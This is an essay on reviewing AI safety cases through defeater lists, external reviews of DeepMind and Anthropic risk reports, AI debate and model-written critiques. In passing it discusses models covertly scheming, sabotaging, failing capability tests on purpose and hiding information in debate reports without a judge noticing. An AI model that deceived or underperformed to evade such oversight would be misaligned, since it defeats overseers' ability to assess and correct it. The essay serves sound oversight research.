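*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety case which claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". A reviewer can search for defeaters by adding "unless" after each step of an argument and trying to finish the sentence.

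The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and safety engineers later added undermining ones. Applied to the coding agent, they look like this:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, another team has already seen the agent do serious damage.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, a broken script recorded a failure whatever the agent did in the tests.
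- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if true, doesn't support the claim. For example, the agent failed the tests because it ran out of time.

Both facts that the deployment document omits are undercutting defeaters, so a reviewer who checks only whether its statements are true will find little wrong with it.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method called eliminative argumentation on this idea. In their view, engineers should become more confident in a claim as they eliminate reasons to doubt it. Engineers list the defeaters they can think of for each claim, inference and piece of evidence, then look for evidence that eliminates each one. If they eliminate five of the eight defeaters they identified, they write the result as 5|8. This score is not a probability of 5/8, because the remaining three defeaters might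 be trivial or fatal, and there may be others that nobody identified.

Under this method, more good results don't necessarily strengthen a safety case. Another 3,000 easy sessions would make most people more confident in the agent, but they wouldn't eliminate the defeater "unless the sessions were too easy".

### How much doubt is acceptable

Under Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, the people who approve a system should have "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They can accept leftover risk, but only if someone has assessed it and the decision makers have been told about it and agreed to it.

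Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case arguing that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. They recommend that outside challengers join the search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Since challengers can raise doubts faster than developers can resolve them, the team also proposes prioritizing defeaters by how far each would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

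A lot depends on what reviewers count as "credible". Suppose they have six stock objections, and each one has a 20% chance of seeming credible against a sound case. If those chances are independent, at least one objection will seem credible

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. Reviewers who reject any case with a surviving doubt would then reject about three quarters of the sound ones.

### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

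*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes such a search in detail. The six reviewers spent a total of about four person-months on it. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

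Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then did its own analysis of hazards before comparing it with DeepMind's. It also assessed criticality, which is how much rigour the case needs given how bad the harm could be, how exposed people are and how easily someone could stop it, and judged it to be high. DeepMind had published no such assessment, and the reviewers also had to define "severe harm" themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

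Two reviewers then checked the logic of every step, each taking one half of the argument and criticising the other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. One new defeater is that the top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covers only harm through covert scheming. Another is that DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, although a deployed model may also have tools, memory and other software around it.

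DeepMind called the ten defeaters it had raised important but still expected its case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Anthropic's August risk report also includes a limitations section, with headings such as "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". This candour is welcome, but readers can easily assume that a developer has dealt with the doubts it lists.

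The reviewers also checked the evidence behind particular claims. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found counter-examples, including the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after releasing faulty software, without anyone acting covertly.

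They judged a formal weighing of the evidence to be the least useful step. Two reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They valued the discipline, but called the outputs "not directly useful" and recommended the step only if time permits. They didn't publish numerical estimates because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

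That may understate the value of the exercise, because the team's assessment of the evidence includes one of the review's best findings. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on noticing that the task required a change to a configuration file, so the team estimated that DeepMind had about three distinct tests. If a model with situational awareness would fail any one test half the time, and a model without it would always fail, then failing eleven independent tests would favour inability by 2¹¹, or 2,048 to 1, while failing three would favour it by only 8 to 1.

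Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous or, as in dialectical inquiry, propose a different decision. In the first, the team argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish inability; in the second, that DeepMind had assumed good human oversight without evidence; and in the third, that product tests can't justify deployment without checks on the organisation and its processes.

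Some of these objections are more useful than others for telling a good case from a bad one. The overlap between the nine tests is a specific fault in this case that anyone can check. But the objection that testing a model from the outside can't establish very low failure rates would count against almost any case that relies on such tests. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, and they may well be right that the whole field's standards are too low.

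There was also no comparison group, so it is hard to say what the structured method added. Many of the concerns were already evident in the team's pooled notes from the first individual reading, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. When the team returned to those notes at the end, it found several significant points that the structured work had never developed. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial. The first reading wasn't a clean baseline either, since everyone had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before.

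The reviewers think their work demonstrates the value of a systematic method. One of them, Bloomfield, helped devise Assurance 2.0, so their verdict is not independent. A fair test would give a second team the same amount of time without the method, and use several cases with planted flaws and some sound ones.

### What METR could see

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated most claims separately on whether the report gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed.

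METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims it rated, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims. It was uncertain about the other claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR could agree with a claim despite faulting the argument for it because an undercutting defeater removes an argument's support for a claim without making the claim false, and METR had other evidence. A reviewer who gives only one verdict can't rate the argument and the claim separately, and may approve an inadequate argument because she believes its conclusion.

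The difference was larger in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. Relying on public use seems reasonable here, because people would probably notice if a model automated a science. In the sabotage review, METR also drew some confidence from weeks of use without major incidents, but this is weaker evidence because sabotage may be rare or hidden.

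Access to Anthropic helped METR drop some unfounded doubts in its sabotage review. Anthropic's answers fully resolved three minor issues, and METR removed two significant issues and six more minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. The DeepMind reviewers had little chance to check their doubts this way, so nobody knows how many of their 20 defeaters a few emails would have resolved.

Access also revealed problems that were not visible in the published text. Anthropic's main evidence on automated research was a survey of 16 staff members, and it reported that none believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic followed up with them, and told METR in correspondence that one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.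 METR also read the questionnaire. The lowest available answer covered every probability below 50%, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which METR thought might anchor people toward understating the model's abilities.

METR found another omission by comparing two reports. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), stated the important assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. The February 2026 report left this assumption out, although part of the argument still depended on it. Reviewers can make this kind of comparison without special access if the developer has published earlier versions.

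Giving reviewers more access hasn't always given everyone else more information. Anthropic could veto publication of both of METR's early 2026 reviews, though it didn't, and METR wants to end that arrangement. The veto still applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

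In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

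### Tools for finding and recording defeaters

Reviewers often record defeaters badly, so a later reader can't tell who raised a doubt or why someone dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to design the Defeater Card, a form with 16 things worth recording, such as how someone found the defeater, which part of the system it affects, the reasoning behind it and the risk that remains after a fix. Requiring a rationale and a defined scope should discourage frivolous objections, and keeping rejected objections lets an auditor check whether the developer dismissed them too easily. The team has tried the cards on two example systems but hasn't yet run user studies, so the cards' effect on reviewers' decisions is unknown.

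Other tools suggest the defeaters themselves. An earlier one by Gohar and some of the same colleagues, CoDefeater (2024), uses a language model to do this. In initial trials on two systems, it found defeaters experts already knew about and some feasible new ones. Recovering known defeaters tests a tool's hit rate, but a reviewer also needs its false-alarm rate, meaning how often it raises a defeater that doesn't apply.

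Suppose a company tries a tool on ten cases with overly restricted tests and ten with realistic ones. A tool that prints "the tests may not represent real use" every time has a perfect hit rate but doesn't help the reviewer distinguish the two groups. If a tool raises the objection for eight of the flawed cases and two of the others, its d′ is about 1.7, which would make it useful. A tool probably couldn't do this from the deployment document alone, because the document doesn't include the time limit, so it would need the test logs.

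Developers can use these tools too, and could prepare a reassuring answer to each defeater in advance. Gohar and colleagues warn that a lack of transparency about defeaters lets people game audits and project false confidence.

### A defeater list for the coding agent

A reviewer who goes through the deployment document and writes "unless" after each step might produce this list:

| Step in the argument | Unless... | Kind | What would settle it |
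|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed the tests, so it can't do serious damage | it had less time or fewer tools than in real use | Undercutting | The test settings, then a repeat under working conditions |
| The same step | it failed on purpose | Undercutting | Serious attempts to bring out its best performance |
| The same step | a faulty script recorded failures regardless | Undermining | The original logs |
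| It completed 3,000 sessions without harm, so later sessions will be safe | the sessions were too easy | Undercutting | A random sample of sessions |
| The same step | the harm appears after a session ends | Undercutting | Later faults traced to the agent's changes |
| The chance of a serious incident is 0.5% a year | the model had no sound basis for the figure | Undermining | The calculation, and the model's record on past estimates |
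| The agent is safe enough to deploy | it has already done serious damage elsewhere | Rebutting | Other teams' incident records |
| The same step | the developer changes the model or its tools after approval | Undercutting | A rule for when to repeat the review |

The score at this point is 0|8. The reviewer has not learned either omitted fact, but she has written down both questions that would reveal them. This may be the method's main advantage over asking generally for reasons against the conclusion. Any step from "it failed the test" to "it can't do it" depends on the test conditions, so someone who examines that step by itself has a good chance of asking about them. This is a guess about how reviewers would behave, and it should be tested in an experiment.

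By Barrett's criteria, she should start with the time limit and the difficulty of the sessions, because either could defeat the argument and she can check both in the logs within a day. Both defeaters are valid, so she can return the document without working through the other six. The DeepMind reviewers say that closer contact with the company would similarly have let them reject the case early and ask for what was missing.

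Suppose the developer repeats the tests properly and resolves all eight defeaters. The reviewer still doesn't know how many she missed, but a second reviewer who makes a separate list can help her estimate the number. If he lists six and four of them are also on her list, he has found half of her eight. If he was equally likely to find any defeater, his six are about half of the total, which would be 12. Between them they have found ten, so about two are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things, especially after reading the same document. The estimate would be more trustworthy if he had worked from the test logs without seeing the model's argument.

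## Debate between two models before a judge

A reviewer searching for defeaters has to think of them herself or hope that a second reviewer will. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, so finding the other's mistakes helps each model win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise models with more knowledge than they have.

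### The protocol and its premise

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said "the most useful true thing".
5. One model wins and the other loses, and training rewards winning.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. Models trained through many debates should learn to give answers that survive criticism, and can then answer without an opponent. A company reviewing a safety argument would instead hold a debate about that argument and act on the verdict.

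Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both models. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. Their example is a choice of holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought about passports learns from this exchange the fact that matters to the choice.

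Debates can be short because they follow a single line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues show how this could work for counting prime numbers, and the same method would work in the deployment example. Suppose one model says that 900 of the 3,000 trial sessions gave the coding agent a real opportunity to do harm, and its opponent says that this is far too many. The judge can't read 3,000 sessions, so the first model splits them into two halves and gives a count for each. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to be split again. After at most 12 splits (2¹² = 4,096), they disagree about a single session, which the judge can read.

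In theory, with perfect debaters, this method could let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose direct solution might take an astronomical number of steps. But the halving trick works because counts can be added. Irving and colleagues concede that it may not work when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence, as in most safety arguments. The judge must also be able to see the disputed item, so a debate about whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the coin stays hidden.

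The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When two programs chose the pixels instead, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. The dishonest program could not fake pixels but could choose misleading ones, much as a safety argument can mislead with true sentences. The honest program could respond by revealing other pixels. The result is encouraging about selective evidence, but the judge had no human biases and both programs could see the whole image.

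An argument can also be so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Because of such arguments, a judge can't conclude that a claim is true just because a capable opponent fails to refute it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol to address this problem.

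### An opposite case that nobody has to invent

Debate gives the reviewer an opposing case, which can include facts she doesn't have if the debaters can read the test logs. Half of the people in Recchia's 192-person experiment also read arguments for both answers, but neither side's arguments rebutted the other's. In a debate, each side can respond to the other's objections, which gives the reviewer some idea of which objections can't be answered.

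However, researchers assign the dissent in most debate experiments. They give one model the right answer to defend and the other the wrong one, because they need to know whether the judge chose correctly. So, as with a devil's advocate, the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that the opponent objects.

The original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, avoids this by letting each model choose its answer, so neither has to lie and both may defend the same one. If both models say the tests were too restricted when either could have gained by disagreeing, that is some evidence that the tests were too restricted. The evidence is weaker if the debaters are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

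Assigning sides may also affect how well the models argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. This helps the judge when the model's belief is correct, but when both debaters share a mistaken belief, the one assigned the correct side will probably argue less persuasively.

### Hidden stories and assigned consultants

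In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates about the same kind of question. The debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and the judge could question them. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an assigned answer and responds to the judge's questions.

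*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the story from the judge, used language models as debaters, and found that debate helped. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer by themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise describes debate's gains over consultancy as smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in the hidden-story experiments.

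Debate seems to help most when it brings out facts the judge lacks. For this to work in a safety review, the debaters would need to be able to read the test logs, as the debaters in these experiments could read the story that was hidden from the judge.

Consultancy is a natural comparison because it is much like the situation of a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They also note that many errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But the experiments usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. A real model arguing for the answer it has chosen would normally be right more often, so comparisons with assigned consultancy exaggerate the benefit of debate.

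### What a consultant does to a judge

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this exaggeration can be. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views, to judge factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The participants questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds in 448 sessions, and a single GPT-4o consultant in another 448. The models could use reference sources.

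Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published breakdown makes it possible to separate discrimination from criterion in the consultancy sessions:

| | Consultant right (218 sessions) | Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed beforehand | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Judge agreed afterwards | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

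Talking to a consultant made judges far more willing to accept its answer but hardly any better at telling whether it was right. Their final d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was close to the roughly 0.6 in Recchia's 192-person experiment. For debate, if judges were about equally accurate on true and false claims, d′ rose from about 0.67 to 1.05, which would be a real improvement. These figures are rough because each person judged several claims.

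The breakdown also gives an idea of how a better consultant would do. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, they would have scored

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%,

slightly more than with debate. The break-even point is a consultant that is right about 70% of the time. Debate's 10-point advantage therefore comes largely from how often the researchers made the consultant argue for something false. For a safety review, overall accuracy isn't the only concern. The reviewer most needs help on the occasions when the developer's model is wrong, and in those sessions the consultant won over many judges who had started with the right answer. Among those with mainstream views, 60% abandoned it.

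Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score and better than the consultancy score.

People who started with sceptical views gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. The study therefore gives little evidence that debate is especially good at overcoming unorthodox prior beliefs.

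### Correcting mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people, most of whom judged only one question each. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, people picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The main results were:

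| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 92 people |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 89 people |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 80 people |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 72 groups |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 72 groups |

The improvement after an ordinary debate was statistically significant, as were both voting results. Neither consultancy nor debate followed by a related question produced a significant change.

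The debate group's 16-point gain looks less impressive because the group began below chance. Its final score of 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it isn't clearly better than chance. It is also only 9 points above the consultancy group's final score, and that difference has a standard error of about 8 points.

Two other parts of the data are more convincing. First, 19 people in the debate group switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way, whereas in the consultancy group 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Random guessing would not produce a split as lopsided as the debate group's. Second, the study included two more groups who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three debate groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of about 10 points is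 probably a better estimate than 16, and with that many people, 59% is clearly above chance.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68, and people who were very confident after a debate were right more often than others. In a pooled sample, accuracy was about 61% overall and 74% among those whose confidence was at least 75. A company could therefore send cases back for more work when its judges remain unsure.

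The debates differ from the deployment example in how the wrong side misleads people. In a debate over whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them, the model with the false statement wrote that nobody had built an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic passenger flight. The other model could cite Concorde, a well-known counterexample. The deployment document contains no false factual statement for an opponent to expose. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions needed specialist knowledge but little complex reasoning, and that no domain experts had checked the statements.

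Results for AI judges were mixed across more than 75,000 decisions. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. This supports the idea that debate works mainly by providing missing information. A weak judge may still benefit from more exchanges, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found when it added an extra rebuttal.

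### When presentation changes the verdict

If two debaters have the same facts, the more polished one may still win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The models could interpret the evidence but not invent any, so these debates resemble a misleading safety argument more closely than the supersonic debate does. In most of the detective-story debates, one side argued in a style intended to sway the judge.

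Slanting one side's presentation moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. A judge's chance of reaching the correct verdict therefore differed by about 17 points depending on which side had the slant. The estimates for the four individual styles were similar, between 7 and 11 points, but none was significant, and each style had too few readers for a precise result. Liu and colleagues selected the slanted versions for their potential to influence judges, so ordinary debates may be less affected.

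Only 30% of people correctly identified the slanted side, and only 11% identified the style. Of those who identified the side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the slant may have protected them, but they answered the question about it after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the gap may reflect the stories themselves. It is still a good reason to control the order. Irving and colleagues suggest having both models write at the same time, or holding the debate twice with the roles reversed. Carro and colleagues had both models write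 at the same time and also swapped the order in which the arguments appeared.

People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. This may just be because better judges pay more attention to physical evidence. But a safety reviewer could easily adopt the habit by opening the logs the debaters cite before deciding who argued better.

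### Juries

A single judge may have a bias that one debater can exploit, and training could teach models to find it. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Konstantinos Voudouris and others develop this into a theoretical case for diverse juries. They argue that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and that jurors with different weaknesses would make this harder.

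The arithmetic shows why diversity matters. If each of three judges is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each of three jurors is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of a jury of seven would be right 71% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 29%. Adding similar jurors therefore makes the verdict worse when an argument misleads most of them. If the argument instead exploits a weakness that only one of three jurors has, and she is right 40% of the time while the other two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 66% of the time. These figures assume that the jurors' errors are independent, and nobody knows how much the weaknesses of real reviewers differ.

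The same arithmetic partly explains the voting result in the study by Carro and colleagues. They formed the 72 juries after the experiment, by grouping people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of those 216 people rose by about 13 points as individuals and by 19 points as juries. Voting made the juries less accurate than individuals before the debate, when most people were wrong, and more accurate after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any procedure, but its lead over a simple majority came from only two of the 72 juries.

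Discussion did not make people more accurate. The groups that talked after the debate were 63.0% accurate before they talked and 62.2% accurate afterwards. This is another reason to collect separate verdicts before any meeting.

Among AI judges, juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries of seven that mixed different models and gave them different personas. In juries made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Outvoted judges in those uniform juries gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. It isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped the mixed juries.

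For the coding agent, jurors should differ in what they are likely to overlook. Someone who runs capability tests would probably ask about the time limit, while an engineer who maintains old code might ask about faults that appear months later. Three people who differ in age and politics but have all read the same document could easily miss both.

### What the opponent should argue

One model would argue that the coding agent is safe enough for 50,000 sessions a year. The other should argue that the evidence doesn't show this, as in a counter-case, because it can then win with one undercutting defeater, such as the time limit. If it claimed instead that the agent will cause serious damage, it couldn't prove the claim, and the judge might approve the agent because of the exaggeration.

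Irving and colleagues have a similar rule, under which a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the other side's arguments to win, even if the rest are good. They worry that judges will find this unnatural and give the other side credit for a convincing point that remains. In the deployment example, a judge might think that 3,000 clean sessions make up for one bad set of tests. She should ask whether the conclusion still follows without the tests.

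The opponent's claim that "the evidence doesn't show it" can also be too easy to defend if the judge rejects any argument that leaves some doubt. Irving and colleagues see the same danger in letting debaters claim ignorance, and require them to justify the claim. A company could set a standard before the debate, for example that the agent must have failed the tests with the same tools and at least as much time as it would have in real use. The debaters would then argue about whether the evidence meets that standard, and the opponent could lose.

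A judge who only chooses the more convincing side may also apply too low a standard. If she is 60% sure that the agent is safe, she will choose the side arguing that it is, although the company may want her to be 95% sure. She should therefore estimate the probability that the agent is safe as well as choose a winner.

Suppose the debaters can read the logs. The opponent quotes an entry showing the agent had 30 minutes for each test, although a real session lasts four hours. The first model replies that the agent had stopped making progress after ten minutes. The judge can check both statements in the logs, and if the reply is correct, the time limit matters less than it seemed. The opponent may then point out that the agent was stuck because it lacked a tool it will have in real use. A list of defeaters would have given the judge the first objection, but probably not the reply or the opponent's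 answer to it.

### A framing that both debaters share

Debate exposes an omission only if the opponent knows about it and can use it to win. In the deployment example, if the model left out the time limit because it knew the limit weakened its case, a copy of the same model would probably know too, and would now have a reason to point it out. If the model didn't realise that the limit mattered, the copy may not realise it either. Debate should therefore work better against deliberate omissions than against blind spots. An opponent from another developer might have different blind spots, although models trained on similar text could still share many.

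The question put to the debaters can also exclude relevant risks. If it asks whether the agent will cause harm during its sessions, the opponent gains nothing by mentioning faulty code that causes trouble six months later. Both models could argue honestly and well, and the judge could reach the right answer to a question that is too narrow. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate that relies on a premise both models accept but the judge doesn't. A premise that the judge also accepts without noticing is worse for a safety review, because nobody has a reason to question it.

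Debaters have some freedom over what the judge learns even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a debater makes a long series of numerical reports and its opponent can challenge any that are too inaccurate. The debater can shift each report slightly without losing the debate. These shifts carry information about a separate matter that the judge was not asked to decide, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking for persistent shifts across several rounds, which would limit this particular strategy.

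That result is about hidden information in numbers, and it doesn't show that real models frame debates this way. But Holland and colleagues also make the broader point that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, which applies directly to safety arguments. A model could win an argument about the test conditions fairly and still leave the judge thinking that capability tests are the only thing worth asking about.

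A developer that supplies both models, writes the question and chooses which files they can read has framed the debate before it starts. In the deployment example, the reviewer should write the question herself, using the list of harms she made before reading the developer's argument. She should also give both models the original logs and let them argue that her question is the wrong one. Nobody has tested whether these steps would reveal the delayed faults, but they would at least give the opponent a reason to mention them.

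## Critiques written by models

Instead of staging a full debate, a company can ask one model to assess the safety argument and give the reviewer its assessment. This critic may agree with the argument, and it doesn't have to defend a rival answer. It can object that the capability tests were too short without claiming that the coding agent is dangerous. Because the critic was free to agree, the fact that it objected is itself some evidence against the argument, unlike an objection from a debater assigned to object.

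A reviewer who considers the opposite can draw only on her own knowledge and the document. A critic that has read the test logs can give her a reason she lacked, such as the time limit. But the critique is also fluent text written by a model, and it can become a second anchor.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. Paid labellers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who didn't. When other people had written a summary to mislead, labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

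Most of the flaws that assisted labellers listed came directly from the model. They took about as many from it as an unassisted labeller listed in total, so they must have added only about half that many of their own. This may be harmless, since the model had already named some flaws they would have found, but it could also mean that they searched less.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough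 reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own.

The team also ran a critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed that it was serious 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critiques found a serious problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some readers.

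Longer critiques are more likely to contain the real flaw, and also more likely to contain a false one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for deciding which comments a critic should show. If a comment is correct with probability *p*, a correct comment saves *S*, checking it costs *V* and a false alarm does further damage *F*, its value is

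*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is positive when *p* is above (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose that *V* and *F* are each an hour of work. If a bug would cost 10 hours, a comment is worth showing when it has at least an 18% chance of being right. If the flaw would cost 1,000 hours, 0.2% is enough.

OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues work, chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A safety reviewer should accept more false alarms. She still can't work with a tool whose objections are correct only 0.2% of the time, because she would have to check about 500 of them for each real flaw and would probably stop reading long before she found one.

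OpenAI's critic caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code, so it had become better at telling real problems from false ones, not just stricter. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a critic that can open the original logs and repeat a test.

### Reading a critique without adopting it

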